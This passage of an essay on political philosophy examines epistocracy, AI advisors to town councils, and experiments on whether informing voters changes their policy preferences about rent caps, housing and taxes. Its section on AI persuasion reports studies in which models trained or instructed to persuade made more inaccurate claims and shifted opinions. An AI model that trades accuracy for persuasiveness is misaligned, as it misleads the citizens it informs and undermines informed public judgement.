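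Estlund thinks political power needs a justification that a wide range of reasonable people could accept, including many who are mistaken but not those who are "crazy or vicious". Claims to superior wisdom rarely meet this standard. Estlund's *Why Not Epistocracy?* applies it to John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. A reasonable person can agree that education helps people govern and still doubt that educated people would govern better, because they may share other traits that distort their judgement. If the people who sought education were more racist than the rest, their racism might cancel the benefit of their education.

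Caplan replied that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us", and in Cato Unbound he called Estlund's standard close to a circular defence of democracy. In *On Bosses* (2006), also in Cato Unbound, Estlund agreed that majorities boss people too and that some bosses are legitimate, but maintained that knowing best doesn't make a boss legitimate. Mulligan objects that Estlund's standard would rule out every plausible system, including democracy, since reasonable people can object to all of them.

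Jason Brennan reverses Estlund's question in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), arguing that even if knowledge gives no one a right to rule, incompetence can disqualify people from ruling others. Brennan imagines a jury that ignores the evidence and convicts the defendant. Enforcing that verdict would be wrong even if it happened to be correct, because the defendant has a right to a competent decision. Voters also impose serious decisions on people who can't refuse them, so Brennan proposes limiting the vote to citizens who show enough competence, perhaps by passing an exam. He concedes that reasonable people could object to any such exam, but considers it less unjust than letting incompetent voters decide.

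One reply is that an exam may pick the wrong people. In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, Ingham and Wiens draw an analogy with statins, which lower the risk of heart disease. People who take statins may still have more heart disease than others because they were at higher risk to begin with. Similarly, suppose learning economics raises anyone's chance of choosing the better housing policy by 10 percentage points. If most people who learn it are owners who would otherwise have chosen correctly 45% of the time, they reach only 55%, while everyone else might already be at 60%. Ingham and Wiens don't claim that this is the case, only that no one has good reason to expect an electorate chosen by exam to do better.

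Other critics focus on what a competent minority wouldn't know. *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem* (Gibbons 2022) describes María Pía Méndez's argument that a well-informed but uniform group would lack reliable information about what less informed citizens want. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, writing in *Reason*, is sympathetic to Brennan's criticism of democracy but suspects we don't know enough to make the alternative work well.

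Brennan has also discussed a system that excludes no one from voting. Nintil's *In defense of Brennanian epistocracy* explains that this system would correct the votes with a statistical estimate of informed opinion, as modelled democracy does. But this turns an estimate that could have been advice into the decision, which again raises Estlund's question, here about what gives the model its authority.

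### When advice becomes authority

Estlund's argument limits authority much more than advice. *Authority and Expertise* (Viehoff, 2016) defines authority as the power to impose duties on people at will. If a council has authority over rents, owners must obey its rule because the council made it, even if a different rule would have been better. Advice creates no such duty. An advisor that says "the cap will reduce the supply of flats, for these reasons" asks only that people consider the reasons, so it doesn't need to show that it has a right to rule.

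Viehoff also explains why a very accurate advisor still wouldn't have authority. Obeying an expert helps people only if they can identify the expert more easily than they can judge the question themselves. Suppose a resident judges housing policies correctly 55% of the time and hears from two rival advisors, one right 80% of the time and the other 30%. If the resident can't tell them apart and tosses a coin to pick one, they will still be right 55% of the time. In a diverse society, people also have reason to trust different experts, so Viehoff doubts that any expert could have authority over everyone. Voters may still consider expertise when they choose representatives, and so may a town when it chooses an advisor.

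An advisor can gain authority without anyone granting it. An official may accept its recommendations out of habit, if only because rejecting them requires an explanation. A council that follows its advisor in 198 of 200 decisions may simply be getting good advice. A better test than the rate of agreement is to insert a few plainly flawed recommendations and see whether officials catch them before a vote. If they don't, the advisor is making the decisions, even if the law gives that power to the officials.

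Brennan's jury argument applies to those officials too. Brennan describes a physician who prescribes whatever drug a witch doctor reads in a bowl of alphabet soup. The physician acts wrongly even if the drug turns out to be right, because the method exposes the patient to too much risk. An AI with a good record is a far better guide than alphabet soup, but an official who has never checked its record on similar laws can't know that.

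Citizens are usually in a weaker position than officials to check an AI's advice. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy paper about AI and misinformation, describes a circular problem. To know that a system has labelled a claim correctly, people need to know that its method is reliable, but to know that, they need to know which of its labels are correct. The paper argues that deferring to AI can create a false sense of security. It recommends treating AI as one source among many and relying on the people who pass information from experts to the public to challenge the AI and each other. With policy forecasts, people can also eventually check the AI against the results.

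A public might also choose to give an AI more than an advisory role. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey by IE University in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, compared with 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. One objection to rule by human experts is that it treats some citizens as superior to others. Lechterman points out that this may not apply to an AI, which wouldn't live among citizens or enjoy the privileges of office. People might still feel alienated from laws that didn't come from them, even if the laws served them well. And because an AI's developers are people, their influence over it can still create inequality among citizens.

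### A few developers and many governments

*On Epistemic Domination* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes control over the flow of evidence as a substantial power, because it influences what others believe and what they can justify. A developer whose model advises hundreds of governments has that power over all of them, even if it never intends to use it. Its decisions about which sources to trust and how cautiously to word a forecast, along with any political slant in the model, affect the advice every government receives at once. Voters can remove their own officials but not the developer's staff, who may live in another country.

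Relying on one model also makes errors more likely to be shared. Suppose 100 towns each take advice that has a 10% chance of being wrong about rent caps. If their advisors err independently, about 10 towns will get bad advice. If they all use the same model, there is a 90% chance that none will and a 10% chance that all 100 will. The average number of mistakes is the same, but if every town follows the advice, a shared mistake is harder to discover because no town has tried a different policy for comparison.

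Governments can reduce this dependence by using several developers' models, as Špecián suggests for assemblies, provided the models make different mistakes. A town with its own analysts also has someone who can tell the council when the model is wrong about local conditions. Small towns that can't afford their own analysts could share a team that doesn't depend on the developer.

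## Whether informing people changes what they ask for

Informing people before asking them is worthwhile only if those who learn how a policy works sometimes ask for a different one. Information can change what people believe a policy will do, which policies they support, and how they act, such as how they vote, but one change doesn't always lead to the next. A tenant may accept that a rent cap will reduce the number of flats to let and still want the cap, or may stop wanting it and never tell the council.

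### Teaching people about housing supply

Elmendorf, Nall and Oklobdzija, who surveyed Americans' beliefs about housing, also tried to change those beliefs. In *Do Housing Supply Skeptics Learn?* (2024), they tested four explanations of the idea that when a region gains many new, expensive homes, richer households compete less for older ones, which then become cheaper (quoted in Davis Vanguard's *UCD Law Professor Examines Whether New Information Can Lead to Support*). One summarised economic research and another compared homes with cars. The third was an advocacy group's video that likened the housing market to a cruel game of musical chairs, and the fourth was a written version of the video.

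All four explanations made people less sceptical that new homes lower prices, according to *Cruel Musical Chairs* (2024), a summary by California YIMBY, which campaigns for more housing. Support for policies was harder to change. The video had by far the largest effect on it and the research summary had a clear effect, but the car comparison and the written version of the video had no statistically significant effect.

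The paper's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *How to persuade to YIMBY?*, reports effects of 0.15 to 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of public opinion to between the 56th and 62nd percentile. The video was two to three times as effective as economic information or political messages usually are. California YIMBY reports a slightly larger effect from the video, 0.35, on support for market-rate housing.

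Participants could also write to their state lawmakers, and none of the explanations significantly changed how many did. An analysis the researchers hadn't planned suggests that the video led to more messages asking for market-rate housing. Unplanned analyses are more likely to pick up chance patterns, so this is only weak evidence that the video changed behaviour.

The video and its written version made the same argument, but only the video clearly changed what people wanted. People may have paid more attention to the video, or its pictures may have persuaded them in a way the argument alone didn't.

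People can also accept the lesson and still reasonably doubt the policy. The four explanations covered what happens once a region has many more homes, but not how builders respond to looser rules. One Davis Vanguard reader, whose job had been to find new markets for housebuilders, replied that builders release homes in phases and never build enough to bring prices down.

Nall (2025), in *Can Economic Fact-Checking Remedy Incorrect Beliefs About Housing Markets?*, expects ordinary voters to be easier to teach than activists and officials who already doubt that building housing helps, because those activists and officials have well-formed views. But people whose beliefs are weak may not keep what they learn, so an advisor that relied on a single lesson about housing should ask them again some months later.

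### Correcting a belief about rent control

In a Spanish experiment reported in *Do giving voice and social information help in revising a misconception*, Brandts, Busom and Lopez-Mayan (2025) asked 1,432 people whether a rent cap would give more people access to housing. Everyone then watched a video of less than three minutes. It said that the common belief that caps increase access was wrong, explained research on the harm caps do, acknowledged concerns about fairness and suggested other policies.

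One group saw only the video. The other three could also give reasons for their opinion and comment on the video. Two of those groups then learned how earlier viewers had reacted, either overall or separately for people who had started with a particular opinion and reason.

| What participants received | Thought a cap would help, before | Thought so afterwards | Would vote for a cap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
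| Video only | 77% | 32% | Not asked |
| Video and a chance to comment | 79% | 37% | 47% |
| The same, plus earlier viewers' overall reactions | 77% | 31% | 40% |
| The same, plus reactions by initial opinion and reason | 80% | 26% | 31% |

Beliefs changed a great deal in every group. Support for a cap probably fell too. Brandts and colleagues didn't ask about voting before the video, but in a 2023 poll 75% of Spaniards supported rent control, well above the 31% to 47% in the experiment. Among people who had at first thought a cap would help, each one-point change in belief on the five-point scale went with a drop of about 19 to 24 percentage points in the chance of voting for a cap. We would expect this if people wanted the cap mainly for its results.

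About two-thirds of those who at first thought a cap would help said their main reason was that everyone has a right to an affordable rent. These people were as likely to change their minds as those who gave other reasons, so an advisor shouldn't assume that someone who talks about rights would want the policy regardless of its effects. But in the group that could only comment, 47% would vote for a cap and only 37% still thought it would help. So at least a tenth of that group would vote for a cap without believing that it would give more people access to housing.

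The experiment can't show whether the change lasted, because participants gave their final answers within minutes of the video. It also had no comparison group, since everyone saw the video. Some participants may have given the answer they thought the professors wanted, even though the instructions said there were no right answers.

The last row of the table also shows why a change of mind isn't always a sign of learning. Participants in that group moved 0.27 points further on the belief scale than those who only watched the video, although they learned almost nothing more about rents. They learned instead that 46% of one group of former supporters had come to disagree that a cap would help, and that 86% of one group of opponents still disagreed. Brandts and colleagues point out that a reader who averaged these figures would conclude that 66% of viewers disagreed, when 53% of people who saw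 only the video did. Participants may have followed a majority that was smaller than they thought. The researchers also ran the groups in different years, between 2021 and 2023, so some of the difference may have had other causes.

### Which facts change people's preferences

Research on taxes suggests that people respond more to facts about who gains and loses than to facts about the economy as a whole. In *Understanding Tax Policy* (2021), the economist Stefanie Stantcheva showed Americans short videos about income and estate taxes. One explained how taxes redistribute money, another how they can discourage work and saving, and a third covered both. The first and third increased support for more progressive taxes, while the second had little effect on what people wanted.

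With a rent cap, residents might therefore ignore the forecast loss of $515,000 a year to the town but respond to the forecast loss of $2,000 to each home-seeker.

A new belief may not change people's preferences if they don't connect it with a policy or don't trust the government to carry the policy out. In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), Ilyana Kuziemko, Michael Norton, Emmanuel Saez and Stantcheva tested how information about inequality and taxes affected people's views in online experiments with about 4,000 Americans. The information made participants much more likely to see inequality as a serious problem, but barely changed their views on most taxes and benefits.

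The estate tax was the exception. Support for it more than doubled when people learned how few families pay it, and the effect was still visible a month later. People commonly oppose the tax because they fear having to pay it, and this fact addresses that fear directly, whereas people given a figure on inequality still have to work out what the government should do. An advisor should therefore look for the specific belief that support for a policy depends on.

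### Deliberation and action

Deliberative polls change preferences more than most short lessons do. One such poll, America in One Room, brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend in September 2019 (Fishkin et al., *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, 2021). The share of Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from about 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for "baby bonds", which would give each newborn a government-funded savings account, fell from about 62% to 21%.

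Participants from both parties moved away from proposals their own side had favoured, which is some evidence that the briefing wasn't simply partisan. But they also spent the weekend with people unlike themselves and questioned experts together, so the results don't show how much of the change in their views came from learning facts.

Fishkin and colleagues surveyed participants again about a year later for *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*. The participants were more likely than a comparison group to have voted in the 2020 election, which the researchers attribute to greater interest in politics. Deliberation therefore seems to have changed their behaviour, but higher turnout doesn't show that their new policy preferences, on issues such as immigration or tax, lasted.

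Information may lead to action more easily when it reaches people with the power to act. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn research findings and changed their beliefs when they heard them. In another, the researchers told mayors that reminder letters to taxpayers increase tax payments. This information made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

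Reminder letters are cheap and hardly controversial, so the result is weak evidence about whether a mayor would reject a rent cap that most voters want. It does show that informing an official can change a policy even if most citizens never hear about the research. But an advisor that informed only officials would be acting on the outcome objective, because the public's judgement would play no part.

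### When an AI does the informing

Unlike a video, an AI can answer each person's questions, and it can do so for millions of people at once. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and hadn't recovered two months later. A professional fact-checker judged more than 99% of a sample of the model's claims to be true.

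Experiments on candidates and policies have been less reassuring. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues assigned about 2,300 Americans, a few weeks before the 2024 election, to talk to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, models moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Another experiment found large effects on support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics.

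The models persuaded people mainly by offering facts and evidence, and were much less persuasive when the researchers told them not to use any. But some of their claims were wrong. In all three countries, models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-wing ones. The direction in which people's opinions shifted also depended on which model they were randomly assigned, and a well-informed opinion shouldn't depend on that.

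The largest study so far suggests that training a model to persuade can make it less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain talk to 19 language models about 707 political issues, then checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more so. Tailoring arguments to each person had a much smaller effect.

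The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. With this instruction, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5. The falsehoods may not have made the models more persuasive. It seems more likely that a model told to produce as many relevant facts as possible runs out of true ones.

These models are now old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. But a model trained to persuade could still choose accurate facts that all support one side, and checking each claim separately would not reveal this.

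Models not trained to persuade may do better, since those that Hewitt and colleagues tested tended to move average opinion in the same direction as deliberative polls had.

### Telling whether people are informed or only persuaded

Suppose an AI briefs the invented town about the rent cap, and support falls from 80% to 30%. An advisor that opposes the cap should be suspicious of this apparent success. Under the forecast, only the 250 home-seekers have a self-interested reason to change sides, and their switching would leave support at 55%. At least 250 sitting tenants must therefore have turned against a policy that would save them $700 a year.

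Those tenants may have decided that the home-seekers' losses matter more than their own savings, or the AI may have led them to believe that they would lose money too. The council could find out by asking them how the cap would affect their own rent. Tenants who know about the $700 and still oppose the cap have made an informed choice, but any who expect to lose money now hold a different mistaken belief from the one they started with.

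A good briefing should correct false beliefs and leave true ones alone. Costello and colleagues found that the AI didn't reduce people's belief in conspiracies that had really happened. Most research finds that a rent cap lowers rents in the homes it covers, so supporters should still believe that after a briefing on rent control, even if they no longer believe that the cap will make flats easier to find.

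People who are learning should also respond more to strong evidence than to weak evidence. The Brazilian mayors placed more value on studies with larger samples, but they didn't distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries. An advisor could show half of a panel a large, careful study of rent control and the other half a small, poor one. If both halves changed their minds equally, the panel would probably be reacting to the conclusion or the presentation.

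Another check is to have both sides brief the whole panel, but in different orders. Half the panel could hear the case for the cap first and the other half the case against it, with fact-checkers reviewing both. If the two halves disagree after one briefing but agree after both, the final result doesn't depend much on which side spoke first. If they still disagree after both, the order or style of the briefings is affecting the result.

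Before residents hear a recommendation, the council could also ask what they expect the cap to do. It could ask again after giving them the facts, and only then ask which policy they prefer. If their preferences change but their expectations don't, they have probably responded to something other than the forecast. They may have heard a good moral argument, which is a legitimate reason to change their minds, but the advisor shouldn't report that they corrected a factual mistake.

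The persistence of a change in opinion is useful but weaker evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of their models' effect on opinion remained after a month, so persuasion by a partly inaccurate model can last too. People may also forget a fact but keep an opinion they formed for good reasons. A resident who no longer remembers how many flats the town was forecast to lose may still be right to oppose the cap. A follow-up survey should therefore ask what people believe as well as what they want.

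### Changing the policy instead of people's beliefs

If a town is briefed on a policy, many people will miss the briefing or not believe it. An advisor could instead look for a version of a good policy that people support even if their beliefs don't change. Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026) tested this in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, using the same game as Dal Bó and colleagues, in which many students had voted against a tax that would have left them better off.

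The tax makes cooperating the better choice for both players, but it also lowers every payoff. Ghidoni and colleagues added a "priority" rule that, when only one player cooperates, transfers points to that player from the one who defected. They tested the rule with and without the tax. The table shows your points under each version.

| What the two players do | No reform | Tax | Tax with priority | Priority only |
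|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| You cooperate, the other defects | 3 | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| You defect, the other cooperates | 11 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Both defect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Share who voted for the reform | | 27.5% | 41.7% | 70% |

In the experiment, held in Valencia, 120 people voted on each reform after playing five rounds without one. A pessimist who expects the other player to keep defecting gets 5 points without a reform. Under the tax, they would expect only 2 points from cooperating, so they vote against it. They would expect 7 with priority added and 11 with priority alone, so they vote for either of these reforms. Once one is in place, the other player has the same reason to cooperate, so both get 8 or 9 points and no one receives the prize that attracted the pessimists.

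The votes fit this explanation. Under the tax, people who expected more cooperation were much more likely to vote for the reform. Under priority alone, their expectations made almost no difference, so people no longer had to predict others' behaviour correctly to make the better choice. Once in place, all three reforms increased cooperation by more than 50 percentage points in every round.

Adding priority to the tax helped less because many people were too optimistic about the existing game. Someone who plans to defect and thinks half the other players will cooperate expects an average of 8 points without a reform (half of 11 plus half of 5). Cooperating under the tax with priority earns no more than that, only 7 or 8 points. Priority alone guarantees at least 9 points to anyone who cooperates.

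Experience corrected people's beliefs only about the policy they had lived under. People who had voted against a reform but then played under it raised their estimate of cooperation under the reform by about 15 percentage points, but their beliefs about the old game hardly changed. In another version, people began under the tax with priority and then voted on whether to keep it. 61% voted to leave it for the worse game, even though it was working. This complicates the case for policy trials, because people who have seen a policy succeed may still expect too much from the alternative.

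Ghidoni and colleagues see similar incentives in some real policies. Some countries give registered organ donors priority if they need a transplant. A person who doubts that others will register has a strong reason to register, since they would then be ahead of most people in the queue. If everyone registers, no one gains priority, but more organs are available. California's solar programme likewise gave larger rebates to people who installed panels early.

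The method has limits. Even under priority alone, 30% voted for the worse game. Compared with the tax with priority, that reform both removed the tax and raised the prize from 5 points to 8, so the experiment can't show how much each change mattered. The players could read every payoff in a small table, whereas voters have to trust a government to deliver a prize years later. The government must also be able to see who has cooperated. A registry makes this easy for organ donation, but a council would struggle to identify landlords who kept flats they would otherwise have sold.

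The experiment also concerned a good policy that people reject, whereas a rent cap may be a bad policy that people want, so the advisor would have to make an alternative more attractive. For example, the town could allow more building and promise each of its 800 tenants and home-seekers $1,500 a year if rents then rose faster than in similar towns. Residents who think new homes push rents up would expect to receive the money, while the advisor would expect the town to pay nothing because it forecasts that they would lower rents. If that forecast were wrong, the promise would cost $1.2 million a year, so the town would need good evidence for the forecast before making the promise.

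Winning support this way doesn't make it informed. Pessimists who voted for priority alone expected 11 points and usually got 9. They had no reason to complain, because they would probably have had 5 otherwise, and they would have supported the reform even if they had predicted its results correctly. But a government could use the same method to sell a harmful policy by promising a generous prize it never expected to award. An advisor that recommends such a design should say openly that it doesn't expect anyone to collect the prize. People who believe the advisor still have a good reason to support a reform that works, and those who don't can still count on the prize if the advisor is wrong.
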